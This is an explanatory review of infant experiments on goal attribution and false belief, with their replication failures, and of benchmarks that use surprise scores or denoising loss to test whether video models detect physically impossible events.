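The replication is strong evidence against the preference that the original study reported, at least with this hill and at these ages. It is only weak evidence against goal attribution, because an infant may understand what the climber is trying to do and still not care who helps it. But it does remove a reason to think that infants use their understanding of goals to judge others.

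### Mental states, rational action or associations

Infants could expect agents to take efficient routes to particular outcomes without having any idea that agents have minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* illustrates the distinction with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. One is that it crossed to get to the other side and the other is that it wanted to be on the other side, but only the second mentions a mental state.

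According to the report, infants first explain actions without appealing to desires or beliefs, an approach it calls the teleological stance. They relate an action to its outcome and the physical constraints of the scene, and expect the action to be an efficient way to produce that outcome under those constraints. On this view, children later extend the teleological stance into a theory about minds.

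In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) instead assume that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of goals, perceptions and beliefs. On this view, as children develop, they mainly learn which mental states lead to which actions.

Baker and colleagues present inverse planning as a formal version of what the teleological stance shares with its mentalistic rival, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". It is compatible with both views because a goal in the formula can be a desire in the agent's head or just the state of affairs towards which the agent's movements tend.

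The experiments on goals also count against a more deflationary view, that infants track associations between shapes, places and movements and attribute nothing to agents. The same jump led to different looking times depending on where a block had stood, and the same pairing of agent and object had different effects depending on whether a second object was present. A critic could probably explain each of these results in terms of associations, but would need a different explanation for each one.

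Most of these experiments can't separate the teleological reading from the mentalistic one, because the agent can see everything relevant. When an agent knows where its goal is, an infant will make the same predictions from the facts as from the agent's beliefs. If the agent is wrong about where a toy is, an infant who works out the most efficient route to the toy's actual location will expect the agent to go there, while an infant who takes beliefs into account will expect the agent to go where it thinks the toy is.

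### Tests of false belief

For more than two decades, psychologists tested children's understanding of false beliefs with a story. A character hides a toy and leaves the room, and someone else moves it. The experimenter asks where the first character will look for the toy when she comes back. Four-year-olds typically say where she left it, while most three-year-olds say where it is now. Many researchers took this to mean that children don't understand that beliefs can be false until they are about four. Others thought that younger children do understand this but can't cope with the language and other demands of the task.

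Onishi and Baillargeon used a nonverbal task. Their 56 infants, with a mean age of 15 months and 7 days, sat in front of a stage with a toy watermelon slice between a green box and a yellow box. An actor opened doors in the back wall, played with the toy and hid it in the green box. On two further trials, she reached into the green box as if to grasp the toy. Each infant then saw one of four events, followed by a single test in which the actor reached into one of the boxes and held still.

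| What happened before the test | Toy's location | Where the actor should think it is | Infants looked longer if she reached into |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watched the yellow box move and return | Green box | Green box | Yellow box |
| She watched the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box | Green box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box while the doors were shut | Yellow box | Green box | Yellow box |
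| She watched the toy move to the yellow box, then it moved back after she had shut the opening | Green box | Yellow box | Green box |

In every row, infants looked longer when the actor reached into a box where she should not have expected to find the toy. The four conditions rule out several simple explanations. If infants had expected her to reach for the toy's real location, they would have looked longer when she reached into the other box in the last two rows. The same would have been true in the second and fourth rows if they had expected her to return to the green box, where she had always reached before.

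Only seven infants saw each combination of event and reach, but the pattern was statistically very clear. Before this study, hardly anyone expected such a result from children who could barely talk. More than 20 experiments with positive results followed within a decade.

Onishi and Baillargeon consider in detail the possibility that infants have noticed that people look for things where they last saw them, and apply this as a rule without any notion of belief. The two researchers find it more economical to suppose that infants attribute beliefs, because infants also seem to predict an actor's search correctly when she has to infer a toy's location from clues. Even an infant who follows the rule still has to keep track of what another person has seen, separately from what the infant has seen.

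*False belief in infancy* (Heyes, 2014) proposes an explanation that requires even less of infants, which is that they look longer at new arrangements of colours, shapes and movements. All the infants had seen an arm go to the green box three times and never to the yellow one, so a reach to the yellow box was new. This would explain why infants in the first and third rows of the table looked longer at it. Infants in the second and fourth rows had recently seen the toy move towards the yellow box, so a movement in that direction was less new. Infants in the third row had seen this too, but Heyes suggests that the actor's sudden return disrupted their memory of it.

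This covers all four conditions, but only if a single movement of a watermelon slice towards the yellow box can make an arm reaching that way more familiar than the reach that infants had watched three times. Heyes concludes that the experiments fail to show that infants understand beliefs, not that infants lack this understanding, and recommends better controls. One is to repeat the experiments with inanimate objects in place of the agent. Another relies on what infants have learned from their own experience. For example, experimenters can let some infants try on an opaque blindfold and others an identical-looking one that they can see through. Both groups then watch the same actor wear the same blindfold while a toy moves. The colours and movements are the same for both groups, so they can't explain a difference in looking.

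### Attempts to repeat the false-belief results

In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce the false-belief findings before building on them. They showed 43 infants of about 18 months an actor who hid a toy tomato in a box, went behind a curtain while it moved to another box, and came back to reach into one of the two. Each infant saw both versions. The infants looked for an average of 21.0 seconds when she reached where she had left the tomato and 18.3 seconds when she reached where it really was. This difference was not statistically reliable, and it was in the opposite direction from the original effect. A sample of this size should have had about a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

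Onishi and Baillargeon advised Powell and colleagues to use doors instead of a curtain, so that the actor clearly couldn't see, and to have a second person move the tomato, since the actor might know about a tomato that moves by itself. Powell and colleagues made both changes and tested 79 more infants. The average looking times were 18.1 and 16.5 seconds, again not a reliable difference. These were not exact replications, because the infants were older than in the original study and each saw both outcomes. The experiments also had no condition in which the actor knew where the tomato was, so they can't show that these infants would have reacted if an actor who knew its location had reached for the wrong place.

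Other tasks in the same paper gave positive results. In one, an experimenter left a toy tiger in a box, and someone moved it to the next box without her knowledge. She then tugged at the original box, which was locked. Of 94 infants, 59 helped by going to the box containing the tiger. In another task, two-year-olds made an average of 2.16 unprompted attempts to tell the experimenter where a hidden toy was if he had not seen it move, compared with 0.97 if he had.

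Powell and colleagues suggest that infants may track whether someone knows about a situation without representing that person's false belief. An infant who understands that the experimenter doesn't know where the tiger is can work out that she is looking for it. But an infant who thinks only that the actor is ignorant can't predict which box she will try, and will look equally long at either reach. An older experiment with a cartoon caterpillar fits this suggestion. When the caterpillar could see where its usual food was, thirteen-month-olds looked longer if it went the wrong way. When tall screens blocked its view, the infants looked about equally long whichever way it went.

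Researchers have also used anticipatory looking, which measures where a child looks just before an agent acts. Southgate and colleagues (2007) reported that 25-month-olds look towards the place where an agent with a false belief will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues did not find this in 48 two- to three-year-olds (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). They then ran a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months, solely to replicate the effect, and again did not find it.

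The failures extend to every kind of non-verbal test. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* lists unsuccessful replications of looking-time tests, helping tasks and especially anticipatory looking. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* followed children from infancy into early childhood and found that, as a group, they performed at chance on the looking-time test of false belief. It also notes that some other laboratories have succeeded with modified versions of the test. Given these mixed results, it would be premature to say that 15-month-olds can't represent false beliefs, but the positive results are too unreliable to use as a benchmark.

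In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, ManyBabies tested something simpler than the understanding of false beliefs: whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is than when it doesn't. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged between 18 and 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. The study therefore doesn't support the suggestion that young children track knowledge and ignorance, though the method may have been too hard for them. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent would go to reach its goal.

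## Are video models surprised by physically impossible events?

Researchers can give the violation-of-expectation test to any model that predicts video, using its prediction error as a surprise score in place of an infant's looking time. They run the model on two matched clips, one possible and one impossible, and count the pair as correct if the impossible clip gets the higher score. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right on average.

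### From prediction error to a surprise score

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Their program slides a window along the clip. The window contains $C$ frames of context and the $M$ frames that follow. V-JEPA encodes the context and predicts the encodings of the next $M$ frames, and a second encoder encodes the frames that really come next. The surprise at position $t$ is the distance between the two:

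$$S_t = \left\| p\big(f(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \right\|_1$$

Here $V$ is the clip, $f$ is the encoder for the context and $p$ is the predictor. The second encoder, $g$, processes the complete window, and the program keeps only its output for the $M$ future frames. The bars stand for the absolute differences added together. The program moves the window along two frames at a time, and the clip's score is the average over all $W$ positions:

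$$\text{average surprise} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{t} S_t$$

V-JEPA's weights stay fixed throughout, and it gets no training on telling possible clips from impossible ones.

Some events are possible but hard to predict, such as an object entering from the side. In a matched pair, the object enters in both clips and raises their average $S_t$ equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A single clip has no counterpart to compare it with, and in that case Garrido and colleagues found that the highest $S_t$ works better than the average.

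A diffusion generator offers no explicit prediction of the next frames. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use the task it was trained on instead. They add noise to a finished clip $x$, run the network to estimate the noise, and measure the error. With the same symbols as in the training formula for diffusion models, the clip's denoising loss is

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon} \left\| \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, c) - \epsilon \right\|^2$$

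where $z_k$ is the compressed clip mixed with noise at level $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over noise levels and samples of noise. Yuan and colleagues use ten evenly spaced noise levels and give both clips in a pair the same noise.

A network should remove noise best from videos like those it has learned to produce. Up to a constant, its denoising loss on a clip is an upper bound on the clip's negative log-likelihood under the model. A low loss therefore suggests a high likelihood, but the bound may be tighter for some clips than for others, so the loss is only a proxy.

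The final score is the plausibility preference error, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the wrong clip. Each scenario has several variations, which differ in things like texture and the shapes of objects. Within a variation, Yuan and colleagues pair every possible clip, $x^{+}$, with every impossible one, $x^{-}$, and calculate

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } L(x^{+}) \ge L(x^{-})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

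They then average this error over the variations. A perfect model would score 0 per cent and a guessing one 50.

Both methods discard the size of the difference between the two clips' surprise scores. A pair with scores of 0.570 and 0.562 counts as one correct answer, and so does a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

### The first benchmarks

Ronan Riochet and colleagues adapted the infant design for machines in 2018 with IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects move and pass behind walls. It tests object permanence, continuity and shape constancy. The clips come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. An outcome that is possible in one clip is impossible in another, so a model can't do well just by rating one kind of ending as more plausible.

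Two well-known systems had help identifying objects. ADEPT (Kevin Smith and colleagues, 2019) works backwards from the image to the objects in the scene, and PLATO (Luis Piloto and colleagues, 2022) uses masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. Because of this help, they could not show whether a network would pick out objects and learn how they behave from ordinary video alone. Garrido and colleagues set out to test this with V-JEPA.

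### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

The tests used IntPhys and two larger collections, GRASP and InfLevel, each with about 4,000 clips. GRASP is simulated and covers a wider range of concepts, including support, gravity, inertia and collision. InfLevel uses films of real objects and tests object permanence, gravity and solidity.

The largest V-JEPA model was correct on 98 per cent of pairs from IntPhys, 66 per cent from GRASP and 62 per cent from InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models produce only text, so the researchers gave them both clips and asked which broke the laws of physics. All three did only marginally better than untrained V-JEPA networks. Qwen2-VL often assigned a probability of about one half to each clip, and Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15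 per cent of cases, which counted as errors.

To break the results down by concept, the researchers trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared the trained models with 20 untrained networks. The table lists the concepts on which training made a reliable difference.

| Benchmark | Concept | V-JEPA, % correct | Untrained networks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
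| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. These results do not match the order in which infants' expectations appear. Solidity is one of the earliest, although expectations about colour come late in infants too. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture precise contacts and that collisions may be uncommon in the training videos.

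V-JEPA fails InfLevel's gravity and solidity tests because it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. In these tests, an earlier clip shows what a container is like, for example whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA no longer has that information when the object drops. When the researchers relabelled the clips as if every container were intact, V-JEPA's scores rose. The untrained networks' scores also rose, which suggests that some of the relabelled pairs can be solved without understanding physics.

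IntPhys also has a private test set, with 3,600 clips for each concept. On pairs from this set, the largest V-JEPA was wrong less than 0.3 per cent of the time for every concept, while people recruited online were wrong 12.5 to 30 per cent of the time. On single clips, V-JEPA's error rates were 19 to 30 per cent and people's were 24 to 38 per cent. Both had the most trouble with violations behind a wall. On single clips with hidden violations of continuity, V-JEPA was wrong 44 per cent of the time and people 47 per cent, not much better than guessing.

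These figures don't show that V-JEPA understands objects better than adults do. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) attribute people's poor results partly to the artificial walls, and people do far better on the newer benchmark, *IntPhys 2*.

Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting encodings instead of pixels. Changing which parts of the video they hid during training made surprisingly little difference. Hiding random patches lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points, and hiding the end of each clip, which is closest to what the test requires, seemed to do slightly worse than the standard method. But the comparison with VideoMAEv2 doesn't isolate the effect of predicting encodings, because the two models also had different training data.

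A result for NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos complicates the explanation further. Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos performed at chance on IntPhys when they compared its predicted pixels with the real ones, but scored about 85 per cent when they compared encodings. They class Cosmos with the pixel predictors because the encodings came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. Its predictions evidently contained information that the pixel comparison missed, so some of the poor results of pixel models may reflect how researchers computed the surprise score rather than what the models had learned.

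### IntPhys 2 and the problem of memory

Bordes and colleagues built a harder successor to IntPhys after V-JEPA came close to a perfect score on it. The new benchmark covers four principles: permanence, solidity, spatio-temporal continuity and immutability. The first three are familiar from the infant experiments, and immutability means that objects keep their shape and structure.

The scenes again come in sets of four clips. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In two of the clips there is a brick in its way, so the ball should hit the brick and change course, and rolling straight through is impossible. In the other two there is no brick, so the ball should roll straight on, and a change of course is impossible.

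Bordes and colleagues rendered the scenes in a video-game engine, with realistic light and shadows. In every test, something is hidden from view, either because an object covers it or because the camera moves away and comes back. Objects tend to stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. Of the 1,416 clips, 1,012 form the main set and 344 form a held-out set whose answers are not public. The other 60 are for checking that a model works properly.

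Three people judged each clip on its own, and their majority verdict was right 96 per cent of the time on the main set. The language models also classified single clips, whereas the predictive models only ranked the two clips in each pair, which is easier.

| Model | Main set, % correct | Held-out set, % correct | Original IntPhys, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
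| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos 4B | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |

The multimodal models in this table were current in 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what such models can do at the end of 2026. The scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and most of the models did worse when they received more frames.

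V-JEPA's score fell from 98 per cent to 54. Realistic scenery doesn't explain the drop well. V-JEPA 2 was right on 54 per cent of the easy scenes, which show brightly coloured shapes on a tiled floor, and on 59 per cent of the hard ones, which are full of realistic objects. Moving cameras don't seem to be the cause either, since both V-JEPA models did somewhat better with them than with fixed ones.

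Limited memory is a better explanation. Bordes and colleagues tracked V-JEPA's surprise frame by frame in one of the simplest scenes, in which a ball rolls behind an occluder. Surprise fell while only the occluder was moving, then rose as the ball entered and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible clips than in the possible ones. The context went back almost 200 frames and included the ball's entrance, but V-JEPA apparently couldn't use information from that far back. This evidence comes from a single scene, although changing the lengths of the context and the prediction gave the same result.

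V-JEPA's best settings on the full IntPhys 2 benchmark covered less than three seconds of video, which Bordes and colleagues note makes most of the clips impossible to judge. If the frames showing a ball fall outside that window, the model can't predict that the ball will reappear, whatever it has learned about objects in general. IntPhys 2 therefore shows that these models don't make usable predictions over several seconds, but it doesn't overturn the result on IntPhys, where objects disappear more briefly.

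Cosmos may lose information about the ball even earlier, while encoding the video. When Bordes and colleagues decoded its encodings of one scene back into images, the ball had begun to vanish from frames where it was still clearly visible in the original video. They speculate that the compression drops small objects.

### Denoising loss in video generators

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 open video generators on 12 simulated scenarios, including colliding balls, a swinging pendulum, cloth, flowing water and moving shadows. They paired possible clips with impossible ones that had the same lighting, camera angle and textures. In the impossible clips, a ball might bounce higher than the height it fell from, or a shadow might disappear while its object stayed.

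Average error ranged from 60.8 per cent for AnimateDiff, an early system, to 43.6 per cent for Hunyuan T2V. Chance is 50 per cent. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones, and most models improved when they received more frames. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

The averages include results far better and far worse than chance. The largest version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 had an error rate of 13 per cent on the pendulum but 64 per cent on flowing water. On waving cloth, eight of the twelve models preferred the impossible clip more than three-quarters of the time. A failure to learn physics can't explain this, because it would lead to errors only about half the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events are visually simpler, and so easier to model. In one of the impossible cloth clips, for example, parts of the flag freeze, and a still patch of cloth is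 probably easier to denoise than a fluttering one.

The same bias could also improve a model's score. If the possible clip is simpler than the impossible one, the model will rate it as more likely for reasons unrelated to physics. The 13 per cent error on the pendulum might reflect knowledge of how pendulums swing, or only that a regular swing is easier to denoise than an irregular one.

Yuan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their measure still captures something about physics. First, they asked people to rate how physically plausible each model's own videos looked, and the resulting ranking agreed moderately with the ranking by denoising loss (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical order). Second, the denoising-loss scores had almost no correlation with the aesthetic quality of the models' videos. Neither result is very strong, because there were only 12 models, and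 the newer ones were also larger and had better architectures.

They also ran nine of the generators on the public part of IntPhys. Hunyuan's error rate was 30.5 per cent, and the others ranged from 43.6 to 51.1 per cent. The best generator therefore had a lower denoising loss on the possible clip about 70 per cent of the time, while V-JEPA scores 98 per cent on the same benchmark. Some of the difference may come from the measures, since the denoising loss covers all the visual detail in a clip and V-JEPA's score ignores much of it.

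The method needs access to the network's noise estimates, which companies don't provide for closed systems such as Google's Veo. Outside researchers therefore can't use it on most of the leading commercial generators.

### How much can a small difference show?

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy based on average surprise is very sensitive to noise. They tested three versions of V-JEPA and a masked pixel predictor on IntPhys 2, and all four models scored between 50 and 54 per cent. They also plotted surprise frame by frame for one pair of clips that all the V-JEPA models got right and one pair that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible clips were nearly the same.

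Even where V-JEPA succeeds, its surprise differs only slightly between possible and impossible clips. On IntPhys, average surprise was about 0.57, and the impossible clip in a pair typically scored only about 0.008 higher, or 1.4 per cent. Surprise varied more than this between scenes, but the difference within pairs was consistent. For object permanence, the difference averaged 0.0078 over 60 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0063. An average difference that large is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

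Random noise pushes accuracy towards 50 per cent, so it can hide a real expectation but can't produce a score of 98 per cent, or error rates below 1 per cent on thousands of private test clips. IntPhys clips also contain unusually little noise. The simulator aligns the two clips in a pair pixel by pixel, and the dataset stores every frame separately to avoid compression artefacts. IntPhys 2 uses compressed video, and details such as clouds can differ between two recordings of the same scene.

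Bordes and colleagues anticipated this problem and recorded each of their five simplest scenes three times. In the scene with the hidden ball, V-JEPA's surprise varied a little between recordings, but much less than it did over the course of the clip. They take this as a sign that the model is somewhat robust to noise. This only partly addresses the problem, because the variation between recordings needs to be compared with the difference in surprise between possible and impossible clips, and that scene showed almost no such difference.

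So the objection barely weakens the IntPhys result, but it is serious for scores near 50 per cent. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported each model's best run on the main set of 506 pairs. A model that guessed would usually score between 46 and 54 per cent, and the best of twelve independent guessing runs would average nearly 54. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.8 per cent, which guessing could produce when only the best run is reported.

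V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5 per cent is harder to explain as luck. On the held-out set, where each model had only one run, it scored 56.4 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. However, Su and colleagues got only 52 per cent from the same model on the same benchmark with their own settings.

Garrido and colleagues also chose the context length that gave the best score for each concept in GRASP and InfLevel. They defend this as a test of whether a model has the necessary information at all, and they did the same for every model, including the untrained ones. With one fixed length, V-JEPA's scores fell a little but stayed above chance. On IntPhys they didn't need to choose a length, because they could take the lowest surprise across all context lengths at each point in the clip.

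### Shortcuts in synthetic clips

Models can also score well by using cues in the clips that have nothing to do with physics. Garrido and colleagues found that networks with random weights could reach high accuracy on some parts of GRASP, which was designed for judging clips one at a time, not in matched pairs. They therefore report gains over untrained networks instead of over 50 per cent. This control is useful but weak, because a trained network could exploit cues that a random one can't detect.

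*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) presents its test as a method for detecting impossible events, but the test also amounts to a stronger control. It uses four networks that learned only from still images. Each network encodes every frame of a clip separately, turning the clip into a series of points that form a path. The test then measures how irregular the path is, for example how sharply it turns or how much its speed varies, and labels the clip with the more irregular path as impossible.

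Individual image networks picked the right clip in 78 to 81 per cent of the pairs from Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, far more than any video generator. On IntPhys 2 they scored 59 to 62 per cent, slightly higher than V-JEPA 2. Internò and colleagues also applied the same measurements to the encodings of V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video. The results were about the same, at 78 and 60 per cent, so training on video gave no advantage here over training on photographs.

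The paper also reports 93.3 per cent accuracy on IntPhys 2 from a rule that uses whichever of the four networks gives the strongest signal. Each network alone is right about 60 per cent of the time, so the gain is surprisingly large, and the individual scores are safer to rely on.

These networks encode each frame without any information about motion, and Internò and colleagues say they don't claim that the networks represent or simulate physics. Most of the path measurements would also be the same if the clip ran backwards. The high scores are most likely because many impossible events involve a sudden visual jump. A ball that teleports, a block that changes size and a clip with its frames out of order all bend the path. A video model could pass many of these tests by learning that scenes change smoothly.

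This shortcut shouldn't work on IntPhys 2, because the ball that changes course is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. Scores of around 60 per cent suggest the pairs aren't perfectly balanced. But the margins of error are four to seven points, and the researchers read some networks at a different layer for each benchmark, which may have raised the scores a little.

Internò and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements might flag clips for reasons unrelated to physics, so they compare them with human brain activity. In an earlier experiment, people watched one object go behind a screen and two come out, while electrodes recorded a signal that increases with the number of objects someone is keeping in mind. Both the brain signal and a measurement from one of the image networks rose after the second object appeared, and both fell when two objects went in and only one came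 out.

But while the objects were behind the screen, the brain signal stayed high and the network's measurement dropped almost to zero. So the network's measurement followed what was visible, whereas the people were still keeping track of the hidden objects. The best clips for distinguishing tracking hidden objects from following what is visible have a long interval out of sight and no visible jump at the end, like the hidden-ball scene in which V-JEPA's surprise did not increase.

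## Do generated videos obey physics?

Researchers use surprise scores to compare finished clips. Having a generator continue an event is closer to how people use it, but researchers then have to decide whether the result is physically right. They have compared generated videos with film of the real event, asked people or AI models to judge them, and measured the objects in them. The choice of method affects the scores considerably.

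### Comparing a generated video with the real event

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 small staged experiments in solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes topples with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. The researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed it with fixed cameras from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second clips.

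Each model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that segment if it can't take video as input. Most models also receive a text description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome. They then generate the next five seconds. In the domino scene, the last input frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. A model that only reproduces what rows of dominoes usually do will show them all falling, but in the real video the chain stops at the duck.

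To compare the two continuations, a program marks every pixel that changes by more than a set amount between frames. The marked pixels form a mask of where things move. Motamed and colleagues then compare the real and generated masks using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. If a ball's path covers 1,000 pixels in each video and the two paths share 500, the IoU is 500/1,500, or 0.33. They calculate it in three ways. Spatial IoU pools all the frames, so it measures only whether things moved in the right places. Spatiotemporal IoU compares the videos frame by frame, so it also measures timing. Weighted spatial IoU accounts for how much movement occurred in each place, which distinguishes a pendulum that keeps crossing a spot from a ball that rolls through once. A fourth metric, the mean squared difference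 between the two videos' pixels, penalises errors such as an object changing colour.

Real dominoes don't fall exactly the same way twice, so the researchers compared the two takes of each experiment and set the scale so that one real take scored against the other gets 100. The best of the eight entries, a version of Google's VideoPoet that accepts several frames, scored 29.5. Runway's Gen 3 scored 22.8, and OpenAI's original Sora came last with 10.0. VideoPoet convincingly showed paint being smeared across glass but failed to show a ball dropping into a crate. When a burning match should have gone into water, Gen 3 instead showed a candle appearing from nowhere and being lit.

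Motamed and colleagues also measured how real the videos looked by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real clip and a generated one and asking which was generated. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, not much better than guessing, and 86.9 per cent for one version of Google's Lumiere. Sora's videos looked the most real by this measure but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight entries, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which is not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two are unrelated.

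Eight entries are too few to establish that. The correlation is negative only because of Sora, and the published scores of the other seven give a correlation of about +0.2. Sora lost points partly because it often cut to a new shot even though the prompt specified a fixed camera, and a cut changes pixels across the whole picture. The individual failures are better evidence than the correlation. Gen 3's candle shows that a video can look real while something impossible happens in it.

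People's judgements roughly matched the ranking. Five doctoral students compared pairs of blurred clips and chose the more physically plausible one. They chose a generated clip over a real one in only 3 of 200 comparisons. When both clips were generated, they chose the one from the higher-ranked model in 67 of 100 comparisons.

### Newer scores and what moves them

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test clips. One prompt had a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but gave no hint of its speed, so a model could reasonably let the ball stop short. In 59 clips, something other than the physical event had set off the motion mask. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and gave each clip its own score:

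$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}} + \sum_{\text{three IoUs}} \frac{v_{\text{IoU}}}{r_{\text{IoU}}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the generated clip's result on a metric, $r$ is the second real take's result, and each fraction is capped at 1. With the changes, the ranking of six newer models agreed only moderately with the old ranking.

Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025, in a single run. With the same prompts, it scored 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. The rewritten prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. A commercial service's score therefore applies only to the month of the test and the way the prompts were written, and some of it reflects camera movement rather than physics.

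*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists results on the revised benchmark, including leaderboard scores as of 23 September 2026. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Score from one image | Score from a video clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | – |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | – |
| Magi-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
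| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |

The paper's own method raises these scores further. It adds extra slots to a generator, fills them with a latent prediction model's forecast of the scene, and trains the generator to bring them closer to what really happens. With the forecast, the score of Cosmos 3 Nano, a smaller relative of the model at the top of the table, rose from 37.3 to 43.6 when generating from one image and from 46.5 to 49.5 when generating from video. Choosing among ten half-finished candidates raised the scores to 45.8 and 52.1. On a version of Wan 2.2, training on the same videos without the forecast barely helped, so the forecast seems to have supplied information that the generator either lacked or wasn't using.

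The metrics reward movement in the same places as in one particular recording, so a score of 52 doesn't mean that the model gets half of its physics right. If a block topples to the right in the recording, a video in which it topples to the left may score worse while obeying the same laws. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can penalise a plausible alternative, and that it doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved. A model could also score fairly well by making roughly the right things move in roughly the right area.

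### Inside and outside the training range

A model may still produce a correct continuation by imitating similar training clips. Researchers can't easily rule this out for a commercial generator, because they don't know what data it learned from.

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) got round this by training diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple two-dimensional mechanics, such as a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball following a parabola. Each model received the first few frames and generated the rest, and the researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

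On new videos with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the errors were tiny. Outside that range they were far larger, and neither bigger models nor more videos of the same kind fixed them. A model that had learned that a free ball keeps its velocity should have been accurate at unfamiliar speeds too.

The models' errors suggest that they imitated the closest training example instead of applying a rule, which Kang and colleagues call case-based generalisation. In one experiment, the training videos showed only fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. When the researchers started the model with a slow ball moving right, the generated ball sometimes reversed direction. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could therefore turn a blue ball into a square.

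More varied training data did help with new combinations of familiar things. In scenes with several interacting objects, increasing the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of videos that people judged abnormal from 67 to 10 per cent.

This second result limits what the experiment implies about commercial generators. Kang and colleagues' models were small and trained only on simulated shapes. A model trained on much more varied video has examples of balls moving at most ordinary speeds, so far fewer everyday events fall outside the range of its training data. If it works in the same way, it should do well on common events and recombinations of them, and fail on events that look like common ones but should end differently.

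### Veo 3's untrained abilities

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that a large generator can go well beyond familiar scenes. Three of the researchers also worked on Physics-IQ. The team gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they examined informally and seven they scored. The tasks included outlining the objects in a picture, detecting edges, completing a symmetrical pattern and showing how objects float or fall. Google hadn't trained Veo 3 specifically for any of them.

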